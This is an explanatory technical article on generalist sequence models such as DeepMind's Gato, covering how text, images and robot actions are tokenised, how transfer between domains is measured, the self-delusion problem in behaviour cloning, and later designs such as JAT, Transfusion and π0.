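# Generalist sequence models such as Gato, and how transfer between domains is measured

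## What a generalist sequence model is, and what transfer means

A generalist sequence model is one neural network, with one set of weights, that treats data from several domains as sequences and predicts the next elements of each. The domains can be as different as written English, photographs, Atari games and the control of a robot arm. The best-known example is Gato, which the AI laboratory DeepMind announced in May 2022. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how Gato uses the same weights to play Atari, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Counting the tasks such a network can do is much easier than finding out whether training on one domain makes it better or worse at another.

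### Predicting the next token

A token is one element of the sequence that a model reads. It may be a piece of a word, a small square cut from an image, or a number that the designers have rounded into one of a fixed set of bins. In next-token prediction the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training data contain the true continuation, so the designers can score each prediction. The score is the loss, a number that falls as predictions improve. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T the usual loss is

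$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the network gives the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gives the true token one chance in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Some papers report the same quantity under the name log-perplexity.

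Developers first train large language models to predict the next token in internet-scale text, then continue with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Next-token prediction applies to any data that can be written as a sequence of tokens, not just words.

Most networks of this kind are transformers, which consist of stacked layers of self-attention. Each layer starts from a list of numbers, a vector, for every token, and computes from it three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer compares the query of i with the keys of the tokens up to and including i, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

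$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}(\langle q_i, k_j \rangle)\, v_j$$

The condition j ≤ i, the causal mask, stops the layer from using later tokens, which would give away the answer.

### Modalities, bodies and demonstrations

A modality is a type of data, such as text, images, audio or robot actions. The review *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024) describes the ultimate goal of multimodal learning as a single model that can perform, or easily adapt to, diverse tasks across modalities. A domain is a family of tasks that share a format. Different domains can share a modality. For example, Atari games and photo captioning both involve images.

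Agents that act also have an embodiment, which is the body they control, with its own sensors and possible actions. Two robot arms with different numbers of joints are two embodiments. Zhu extends the term to software agents with different interfaces and tools.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train one. The designers record an expert, which may be a person with a controller or another program, and train the network to give high probability to the expert's actions. This is the loss above with actions as the tokens to predict, which is why control fits into a sequence model. Zhu points out two weaknesses. The first is that the network trains on situations the expert got into, but once it acts for itself, its small errors lead to situations that the recordings barely cover, and the errors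 compound. The second is that the objective has no explicit mechanism for improving on the expert. A generalist that learns by cloning specialists (models trained for only one task or domain) therefore has those specialists' scores as a rough ceiling, and may well score somewhat below them.

Pretraining is the first and larger stage of a model's training. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model separately for five tasks ends up with five different models.

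### One architecture, or one set of weights

People often confuse two claims about generality. One is that the same architecture, the layout of layers and connections, works for many tasks when trained from scratch for each. The other is that a single trained network performs all of them with fixed weights.

DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, used one design for all Atari games but a separate network for each. In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut puts the later version of DQN at just over a million parameters per game and calls it a collection of neural networks, whereas Gato is a single network with 1.18 billion parameters. Reusing an architecture saves engineers a lot of work and is evidence that the design is flexible, but it isn't evidence that learning one game helps with another, because nothing the Pong network learns reaches the Breakout network. Tasks can help or harm each other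 only when they share weights. Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model are an intermediate case, because each copy can benefit from what the model learned in pretraining but not from what the other copies learn.

### Breadth, parity and transfer

Positive transfer occurs when training on other tasks improves performance on a target task. For example, a pianist who takes up the organ can already read music and has trained fingers, so they get further in the first month than a beginner would. Negative transfer, or interference, occurs when training on other tasks worsens performance on the target task. For example, a driver used to a manual gearbox may reach for the clutch in an automatic car and hit the brake.

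Neural networks can have the same problem. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), a review of multi-task and transfer learning, explains that even related tasks may have contradictory requirements, so that a change to the shared weights that improves one task makes another worse. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, write that transfer is most useful when the target domain has few or no labelled examples, but that even then it is not guaranteed to help.

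A generalist model might offer breadth, parity, and transfer. Breadth means one network performs many tasks. Parity means it performs them as well as specialist models do. Transfer means it performs some of them better because it also trained on the others.

Breadth does not imply parity, since a network can do 600 tasks badly, and it does not imply transfer either. The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play 600 ways. The comparison is literally wrong because Gato uses the same weights for every task, whereas the games on a console share no code. But a large enough network could in principle use different parts for different tasks, and would then behave much like the console.

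Parity and transfer can also occur separately. Researchers test for parity by comparing the generalist with the best available specialist, and for transfer by comparing it with a model of the same kind that did not train on the other tasks. A generalist may therefore gain a lot from its other tasks and still perform worse than a well-tuned specialist, as the first large attempt at such a model did.

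### From MultiModel to Gato

In 2017, researchers normally designed and tuned a network for one problem at a time. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) asked in *One Model To Learn Them All* whether a single network could learn tasks from several domains at once. They trained their network, MultiModel, on eight tasks: speech recognition, classification of ImageNet photographs, image captioning, parsing (working out the grammatical tree of a sentence), and translation between English and German and between English and French, in both directions. Small "modality nets" converted text, images and sound into a common representation. A shared body did most of the computation, and a decoder produced the output one element at a time, starting from a command token that named the task, such as "To-Parse-Tree".

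Kaiser and colleagues also trained the MultiModel on single tasks to see what effect the joint training had. The table gives the share of output tokens each version got right, with log-perplexity (lower is better) in brackets.

| Task | Joint training on eight tasks | Training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66% (1.7) | 67% (1.6) |
| English to German | 72% (1.4) | 71% (1.4) |
| Speech recognition | 41% (4.4) | 23% (5.7) |
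| Parsing | 98% (0.15) | 97% (0.2) |

Joint training made little difference on tasks with plenty of data, but it improved speech and parsing. The parsing gain is easier to see in the share of sentences with a fully correct tree, which rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. Some gain was to be expected because the translation data contain a lot of text. Surprisingly, adding only ImageNet, which provided no extra text, also raised the share, to 12.7%. Kaiser and colleagues conjectured that processing photographs and parsing sentences use some of the same computational primitives.

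The joint model was also larger than the single-task models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training. The MultiModel contained mixture-of-experts layers, in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. The joint model had 240 such blocks per layer, and the single-task models had 60. Every run used the same training settings, and a speech model that gets 23% of its tokens right is a weak baseline. The one-point gain from ImageNet comes without any measure of how much results vary between runs. The MultiModel showed breadth and some sign of transfer to tasks with little data, but it fell well short of the best specialists. The joint model scored 86% on ImageNet by the looser top-five measure, against 95% for the best system of the time. On English-to-German translation, it scored 21.2 against 26.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with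 human translations.

It also never acted on anything. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated control as sequence prediction. Reinforcement learning usually estimates how much reward each situation or action will lead to and improves those estimates step by step. Instead of making these estimates, Chen and colleagues took recorded episodes, good and bad, and wrote each one as a repeating triplet of return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode), state, and action. A GPT-style transformer learned to predict the actions. At test time, the user enters a desired return, such as an expert's score, and the starting state. The network outputs an action, the program subtracts the action's reward from the target return, and the cycle repeats. In a small demonstration, a model trained on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when prompted with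 the highest possible return.

Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated running and hopping bodies, on a scale where 100 is an expert. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 46.4, and CQL, a leading conventional method, averaged 63.9. Results on four Atari games were more mixed, and Decision Transformer lost heavily to CQL on Qbert. Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the best episodes in each dataset. Where data were plentiful, this often did about as well as Decision Transformer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from picking out good behaviour to imitate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names "trajectory stitching", the difficulty of combining pieces of several mediocre courses of action into one good one, as Decision Transformer's central limitation.

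The format matters more for cross-domain transfer than these scores do. Once states and actions are tokens, a network can be trained on control in the same way as on text. Decision Transformer used one architecture but trained new weights for each task, so it could not test whether learning one task improves performance on another. A year later, Gato combined the MultiModel's single set of weights with Decision Transformer's treatment of control as sequence prediction, across more than 600 tasks. It learned control by behaviour cloning, without conditioning on a desired return.

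### The hope and the doubt

DeepMind presented Gato as an extension of the approach that had worked for language: serialise the data from every task and modality into a flat sequence of tokens, and train one transformer on all of it. On this view, the same model can learn a new domain from more data, without a new kind of network. Nando de Freitas, who co-authored the Gato paper, went much further on Twitter. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes him as declaring that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with more modalities and better data.

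Marcus disagreed, and so did Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would bring human-level generalisation. This doubt about scale is much weaker now than in 2022, because language models have since acquired broad abilities in reasoning and tool use. It is also separate from the doubt about transfer, because training on captions could help a network learn robot control faster without bringing it anywhere near human-level generalisation.

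Sourbut, writing as a self-declared devil's advocate, questioned how much Gato transfers between domains. Its control data came from expert policies, many of them trained for more than a hundred million steps each, and he considered the result no more general than that collection of experts. He preferred to call it "multi-purpose". He granted that fitting so many policies into one network was an engineering achievement, and possibly a new technique for compressing them. He guessed that the network recognises each domain from telltale features of the tokens and then handles the domains mostly separately. He proposed checking whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from the network's early layers. This check would show little on its own, since a network that shared a great deal between domains would still have to represent which one it was in. A more direct test is to retrain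 the network without the other domains' data and see whether performance on the remaining domain drops.

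## How Gato turns text, images and robot control into one sequence

How DeepMind built Gato's flat token sequence matters for transfer because it determines what the domains share, how much each contributes to training, and how much of a task fits in the model's context at once.

### From raw data to tokens

DeepMind used a different conversion for each kind of data.

| Data | Conversion | What the network receives |
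|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 | Integers from 0 to 31,999 |
| Discrete values, such as button presses | Written out in a fixed order | Integers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Continuous values, such as joint angles | Compressed, sorted into 1,024 bins, shifted up by 32,000 | Integers from 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into patches of 16×16 pixels | One vector per patch, with no integer |

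The network uses each token's integer as a row number to look up a vector in a table, and training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights. Text and discrete values share some rows, so the integer 12 can stand for a word piece in a news article or a joystick movement in an Atari game. The network has to distinguish them using the surrounding tokens.

A colour patch of 16×16 pixels contains 768 numbers. Gato rescales them and passes them through a single ResNet block, a few layers of image filters that add their output to their input. The block returns one vector of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the vector for a word piece. After that, patches and word pieces go through the same layers.

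Continuous values need more preparation because their scales differ so much. A joint angle may stay between −3 and 3, while another sensor on the same body gives readings in the hundreds. DeepMind compresses each reading with a mu-law formula:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(\mu|x| + 1)}{\ln(\mu M + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\quad M = 256$$

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, and any reading between −256 and 256 ends up between −1 and 1. For a sensor reading of 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

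1. The formula gives ln 51 / ln 25,601, which is 3.932 / 10.150, or about 0.387.
2. The 1,024 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1. The position of 0.387 is (0.387 + 1) / 2 × 1,024, or about 710.3, so the reading falls into bin 710.
3. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,710.

The conversion loses some precision. Token 32,710, for example, stands for every reading between about 0.497 and 0.507. Because of the logarithm, the bins widen with the size of the reading, from about 0.0002 near zero to about 2 near 100. Equal bins over the range from −256 to 256 would each be half a unit wide, and joint angles of 0.1 and 0.4 would become the same token. *WaveNet* (2016) uses an earlier version of the formula to reduce raw audio to 256 levels, and reports significantly better reconstruction than with equally spaced levels. Gato compresses sensor readings this way but puts continuous actions straight into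 the bins.

### The order of the sequence

Word pieces keep the order of the text, and image patches run from left to right and top to bottom. For an agent, each timestep consists of the observation tokens, a separator, and the action tokens, and the timesteps are in chronological order. If an observation has several named parts, such as a camera image and joint angles, DeepMind sorts them alphabetically so that the layout is the same at every step.

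In Gato's real-robot task, a robot arm has to put a red object on top of a blue one while a green object gets in the way. The task comes from a block-stacking benchmark that Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*. At each step Gato receives two camera images of 128×128 pixels. Each image is split into an 8×8 grid of patches, so the two take up 128 tokens. The arm's own readings, such as its joint angles, follow at one token per number. Five action tokens come after the separator: three for the velocity of the gripper in space, one for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. DeepMind's token counts for its stacking data work out at about 157 tokens per step.

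DeepMind also adds learned position vectors to indicate where each token belongs. Each observation token gets a vector for its place within the timestep, so the third joint angle always gets the same one. All action tokens share one position vector. Image patches get two more vectors, one for their row and one for their column. These depend on relative position, which lets the model handle images of different sizes. For example, a patch in the second of eight columns covers 12.5% to 25% of the image's width, which corresponds to entries 16 to 32 in the 128-entry table of column vectors. During training the program picks an entry from that range at random, and during evaluation it takes the middle one.

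### What the model learns to predict

Gato's training loss is the next-token loss with one addition, a mask that switches some tokens off:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l=1}^{1024} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1,\ldots,s^{(b)}_{l-1}\right)$$

The index b runs over the sequences in a batch, and s_l is the token at position l. The mask m equals 1 if that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. The network still takes images and sensor readings as input, but training changes how it processes them only to the extent that this improves its predictions of text and actions.

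There are practical reasons not to train Gato to predict observations. When Gato acts, the environment supplies the observations, so the model never has to produce one. Image patches also aren't encoded as integers, so the network has no list of possible next patches to assign probabilities to. This second reason doesn't apply to sensor readings, which are encoded as integers. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) uses the same scheme of one token per number to train a model that predicts both observations and actions.

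DeepMind did not test whether predicting observations would have helped Gato, but later experiments suggest it might have. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot model on Gato's architecture that turns images into discrete tokens, and reports better performance when the model also predicts future image tokens. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) also reports a gain from predicting observations on six control tasks, provided that observations had only a small weight in the loss.

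The mask also affects how much each domain contributes to training. Nearly every token in a sequence of pure text counts towards the loss. In a stacking sequence, only five of every 157 or so tokens count, or around 33 in a full sequence of 1,024. The formula weights all unmasked tokens equally, so one text sequence contributes about thirty times as many predictions as one stacking sequence. A domain's share of the training sequences is therefore a poor guide to its share of the training signal.

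### The training data

DeepMind trained Gato for one million steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens. Training took about four days on a 16×16 slice of Google's TPU v3 chips. Control data from 596 tasks made up 85.3% of the samples, and eight vision and language datasets made up the other 14.7%. The largest of these was MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news and code, at 6.7%, followed by a set of web pages with both text and images at 4%. Six datasets of captioned images or questions about images made up the rest.

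DeepMind mixed the domains roughly evenly, with some manual adjustment for larger and better datasets. Because the datasets differ enormously in size, the model was trained on some of them many times and on only a small fraction of others. The table shows five of the control datasets. The last column gives the number of passes through each dataset, calculated by multiplying its share of the mix by the 524 billion training tokens and dividing by the tokens available.

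| Dataset | Tasks | Tokens available | Share of samples | Approximate passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 51 | 1.26 billion | 9.5% | 40 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 3.39 billion | 8.96% | 14 |
| Block stacking on the real robot | 1 | 0.98 billion | 1.33% | 7 |
| DM Lab (first-person 3D worlds) | 254 | 194 billion | 9.35% | 0.25 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies) with large random changes | 26 | 791 billion | 3.04% | 0.02 |

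The simulated control data came mostly from specialist reinforcement-learning agents, which DeepMind recorded while they were still learning. Many early episodes were therefore poor, and behaviour cloning copies poor play as faithfully as good play. Decision Transformer dealt with this by labelling each episode with its return. DeepMind instead kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert return for the task.

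The expert return measures a specialist's best sustained performance. It is the highest average return over any window of consecutive episodes. The window is 1,000 episodes long, or a tenth of all the episodes if that is fewer. If a specialist's best window averages 500 points, the filter keeps every episode that scored 400 or more. The filter gives Gato better examples to copy, but it also removes most of the failures. The remaining recordings contain few examples of recovering from a bad position, which makes the compounding errors of behaviour cloning harder to correct.

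### The context limit

Gato's context, the stretch of tokens it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens long. Each step of block stacking takes about 157 tokens, 128 of them for two camera images, so the context holds about six and a half steps. At 20 steps per second, it covers about a third of a second of an episode that lasts 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

Self-attention limits Gato's context length because doubling the context roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. A whole stacking episode takes about 62,800 tokens, which is 61 times Gato's context and would need more than 3,700 times as many comparisons.

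A flat sequence uses the model's limited context unevenly. One token can hold the 768 numbers of an image patch but only a single joint angle. Gallouédec and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each observation and each action one vector, however many numbers it contains. Their model's context covers 19 times as many steps as Gato's in Atari and more than 25 times as many in Meta-World. Gato's format is less efficient, but it can accommodate any new body or sensor without a change to the network.

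The short context matters less in tasks where the current observation shows everything the agent needs. In other tasks, the agent has to remember something, such as which rooms of a maze it has already searched, and a model with Gato's context soon loses that information. DeepMind found that adding Transformer-XL memory when running the model helped. This technique stores the layers' outputs for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. But DeepMind trained Gato without this memory, so the model could not learn what to keep in it.

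### Prompting with a demonstration

Gato receives no label naming its task. An Atari screen makes the game obvious, but the tasks in Meta-World all use the same simulated arm, with observations and actions in the same format, so the first few tokens may not show whether the arm should open a drawer or close it.

DeepMind used prompts to show which task Gato should perform. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task, played by the same agent. Half of these extracts came from the end of the episode, where the finished task is often visible, and half from a random point. To run Gato on a control task, DeepMind starts the sequence with a tokenized demonstration. A program then adds the first observation, and Gato generates an action one token at a time. The program converts these tokens into a command, sends it to the environment, adds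 the next observation to the sequence, and repeats the cycle.

Gallouédec and colleagues ran their own model without prompts. It reached expert level on a fair number of Meta-World tasks but did not learn others at all, including the basketball task. They suspect that the model could not distinguish some tasks, but have not confirmed this.

Large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and a generalist agent capable of it could learn a new robot task by watching a demonstration. In DeepMind's early tests on new environments, however, Gato did not perform significantly better with a prompt than without one, and changing how the prompt was constructed made little difference.

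DeepMind blames the context limit. A third of a second of block stacking might show the arm starting to move towards an object, but not gripping it, lifting it and setting it down. Another possible explanation is Gato's training. The demonstration always came from a task that Gato was also learning through its weights, so the network only had to recognise the task, not work out how to do a new one from the prompt. The tests cannot separate these explanations because they did not use a longer context or a different kind of training. DeepMind used fine-tuning for new tasks instead.

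### Self-delusion

Demonstrations also help with a problem that affects any sequence model that acts: the model treats its own past actions as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including de Freitas, analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and called it self-delusion.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that trains on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that when the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. When the model acts on its own, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. This action becomes part of its context, where it looks like an action by the expert. The model then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, although the true probability is one half.

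The error comes from a single factor in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action, and o the observation that follows. A sequence model that treats its own action like the expert's updates its beliefs according to

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action, because the expert knew θ. It does not belong there when the model chose the action without knowing θ. The correct update leaves it out:

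$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, something the agent imposed on the world rather than something it learned about the world.

Ortega and colleagues show the consequences with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model starts with no preference, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The correct update lowers the probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. The deluded update raises it to 33%, because it treats the pull as an expert's, and an expert would probably have pulled arm 3 only if it were the best. In three sample runs of twenty pulls each, the deluded version settled on a wrong arm twice, while the correct version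 found the best arm every time. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the result.

The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact, because the model's own action then provides no further evidence about it. Most Atari screens show which game the agent is playing, so self-delusion about the task is unlikely there. It is more likely where the expert had information that the model lacks. Gato's data include BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that the program that produces BabyAI demonstrations has access to the whole state of the world, while the agent that learns from them sees only part of it.

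More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem, because they all come from an expert who knew the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training in which the model acts and the expert then shows what it would have done in that situation. Lee and colleagues used a similar method to train their stacking specialist in simulation, although their aim was to correct compounding errors. This kind of training requires an expert who can respond during training. Gato learned from fixed recordings, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning to adapt from recordings alone as an open problem.

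A demonstration in the prompt offers partial protection. Its actions come from an expert, so they are valid evidence about the task, and once the task is clear, the model's own actions have less influence on what it infers about the task. But new steps gradually push the demonstration out of the context. At 157 tokens per step, a full prompt is gone after seven steps. The model then relies on its own recent actions and observations, plus whatever the Transformer-XL memory retains.

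### Why Gato is small

DeepMind limited Gato to 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot in real time. A simulation can be paused while the network computes, but a real block keeps sliding or falling. The stacking robot needs a new command every 0.05 seconds, and a larger network takes longer to produce each one.

Even at this size, DeepMind had to simplify how the model ran on the real robot. It cut the context to a single timestep, which left no room for a demonstration or for earlier observations. It also had the network produce all the action tokens in parallel instead of one after another, so that each command needed only one pass. The model still missed the deadline by about 0.01 seconds.

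A single timestep does not fully describe the arm's state, because the arm responds to commands with a delay. Lee and colleagues therefore gave their agent the last three values of most sensor readings. A model with a context of one timestep has this history only if the readings for that step include past values.

Only the robot had to meet the deadline, but this limited the model's size for every domain because Gato uses a single set of weights. DeepMind expected the limit to rise as hardware and network designs improved. The largest language models of 2022 already had more than a hundred times as many parameters as Gato. Its results therefore show how hundreds of tasks share a fairly small network, and a larger one might have more room to keep the tasks from interfering with each other.

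## Designs that followed Gato

Most designs since 2022 solve one or more of four problems with Gato by giving up part of its uniform format. Gato's context is too short to hold half a second of block stacking. It can read images but not produce them, and it normally generates robot commands one number at a time. The whole network also had to be small enough to meet a single robot's control deadline. Each change to the format also affects which weights the domains share, and so where training on one domain can help or harm another.

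### One vector per observation

JAT, a model by Gallouédec and colleagues, uses two positions in its sequence for every timestep, one for the observation and one for the action. For a simulated body, the program collects all the sensor readings, appends the latest reward, and pads the list to 377 numbers, the length of the longest list in the dataset. A learned matrix turns this list into one vector of 768 numbers. A small image network turns a game screen into a vector of the same size. A window of 512 positions therefore covers 256 timesteps for any body, many more than Gato's window, which covers fewer timesteps with every extra sensor.

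JAT's sensor readings also keep their full precision, because JAT doesn't sort them into bins as Gato does. But JAT outputs a continuous action as a list of numbers and is trained to minimize the squared distance from the expert's action, which is a drawback when expert actions differ in the same situation. If half the recordings steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the output with the lowest squared error is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Gato's bins avoid this because the network can give each side a probability of one half.

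Gallouédec and colleagues also tested whether JAT should predict observations, which Gato's training mask rules out. They mixed two losses with a weight κ:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\mathrm{obs}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\mathrm{act}}$$

The experiment used six training tasks: two Atari games, two Meta-World tasks and two simulated bodies. Without observation prediction, the model scored 94.5% (±1.1), where 100% is the expert's score. With a weight κ of 0.005 on observation prediction, it scored 99.1% (±0.4). Most other small weights made little difference, and a weight of 0.5 seemed to hinder learning.

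Zhu offers a way to understand why predicting observations might help. Given the history h, the joint probability of the next action a and the next observation o splits into two factors:

$$p(a, o \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\; p(o \mid h, a)$$

The first factor is the policy, and the second describes how the world responds to an action. A network that learns both can use the same internal features for each. Recent "world-action models" apply this idea by generating future observations and actions together.

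JAT's result is modest evidence that predicting observations helps a model learn to act. The model was already close to expert level on the six tasks tested, and Gallouédec and colleagues chose the best weight for the observation loss using scores on those same tasks. That weight, 0.005, is also specific to their set-up, because the observation and action losses are on different scales.

### Images as tokens the model can write

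Gato has no list of possible next image patches to choose from. A discrete image tokeniser provides one. It is a separate network that the designers train first, with an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns each region of the image into a vector and replaces that vector with the closest entry in the codebook, whose number becomes the token. The decoder turns a grid of these numbers back into a picture. The main model can then predict image tokens the same way it predicts word pieces.

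Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, worked this way. *Emu3* (2024) describes another early model, which generated images by next-token prediction alone. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes its much larger successor from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a transformer with 34.1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens. The developers trained it with a single next-token loss on more than 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos.

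Emu3.5's tokeniser compresses images heavily. It replaces each region of 16×16 pixels with one token from a codebook of 131,072 entries. The raw pixels in a region take up 6,144 bits (768 numbers of 8 bits each), while the token takes up 17. This can only work because most pixel patterns never occur in real pictures, and it still loses fine detail. An optional second decoder improves lettering and faces in particular.

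Image generation is also slow, because a picture of 1,024×1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens and a standard language model produces them one at a time. The Emu3.5 team therefore trained the finished model a little further so that it could predict all the tokens of an image in parallel and refine them over several rounds. This made image generation about 20 times faster, though the model still generates text one token at a time.

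Designers can also add image tokens to an existing language model. *MoETok* (2026) starts from the pretrained language model Qwen3.5-4B, adds a codebook of about 8,000 entries to its vocabulary, and represents each image with 256 tokens. Because every image token counts towards the loss, one picture can contribute far more predictions than its caption. Designers must therefore choose how to balance reading and generating images, and *MoETok* changes this balance between its two stages of training.

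### Keeping images and actions continuous

The alternative is to leave images as continuous numbers and give them a different loss. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained one transformer with next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. In diffusion training, the program adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The two losses simply add up:

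$$L = L_{\mathrm{text}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here ε is the noise, x_t is the noisy image at noise level t, c is the preceding context, and λ sets the balance. Text and images still form one sequence. When the model generates a start-of-image marker, the program appends patches of noise, runs the diffusion steps, adds an end marker, and returns to text generation.

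Transfusion also changes the attention mask. In Gato, an image patch cannot attend to later patches. Transfusion lets all patches of one image attend to each other, while text still attends only to what came before. Zhou and colleagues found that this change improved image generation.

Transfusion also compares its design with Chameleon's discrete tokens at equal data and compute. The Transfusion model needed less than a third of Chameleon's compute to produce better images, and 21.8% of it to match Chameleon at captioning. More surprisingly, it needed only about 50% to 60% to match Chameleon on text, which both designs handle in the same way. The two image encoders used the same data and compute, and their architectures differed only in the codebook. But the Chameleon recipe also included a lower learning rate and extra normalisation to keep training stable, so the codebook may not explain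 the whole gap, especially on text.

One drawback of Transfusion is that, during training, the text that follows an image is conditioned on the noisy version of that image. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) uses a similar mixture of losses and also conditions text on noisy images.

Robot actions suit this approach even better than images, because they are continuous and the robot needs them quickly. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced an "action expert", a smaller network that generates continuous actions by flow matching, according to the short history in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026). Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives the version below. A is a recorded chunk of actions, ε is noise of the same shape, and τ runs from 0 to 1:

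$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau \mid Z, s, e) - (A - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

The network v takes as input the mixture of noise and recorded action, features Z of the images and instruction, the robot's state s, and its embodiment e. It learns to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the recorded action.

Suppose the recorded command is a single number, 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. When the robot acts, the program starts at −0.4 and takes four steps of 0.25. If the network predicts 1.2 at every step, the result is −0.4 + 4 × 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8.

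Flow matching also solves the obstacle problem. At the start, the noise does not indicate whether to go left or right, so the predicted velocity points to the average of the two. After a step or two, the mixture lies slightly to one side, and the velocity then moves it further to that side. The program takes several steps because a single large one would go straight into the obstacle.

The gain in speed comes from generating many commands at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence that produces 50 future commands in five flow steps. Two arms with six joints and a gripper each need 14 numbers per command, so the same chunk would take 700 tokens in Gato's format. Most of the robots in the π0.7 trials run at 50 commands per second and carry out 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before switching to a new chunk. During training, the developers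 simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds so that the robot would not jerk when a new chunk arrived late. The drawback of using chunks is that the robot spends up to half a second acting on an old plan.

### Starting from a pretrained image-and-text model

Gato was a small network that learned language and vision from scratch, using a small share of its training data. A vision-language-action model instead starts from a model already trained on web-scale images and text, which designers train further to output robot actions.

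Google's PaLM-E (2023) feeds images and continuous sensor readings into a language model (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). It outputs text instructions, which separate control policies carry out. RT-2, from Google DeepMind in the same year, outputs motor actions directly. It sorts each number of an action into a bin, as Gato does, and writes the bin as a token from the language model's existing vocabulary. The network needs no new parts, so it chooses actions with the same weights that store what it learned about words and images.

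Binned tokens become inefficient for fast, precise movements. At 50 commands per second, each joint's value barely changes from one command to the next, so most of the tokens carry little information. The FAST tokeniser (2025) instead compresses a whole chunk of actions together. It rewrites each joint's movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the size of each wave, and merges common combinations into single tokens, much as text tokenisers merge letters into word pieces. A smooth movement needs only a few waves, and so few tokens. *ActionCodec2* (2026) presents a streaming action tokeniser.

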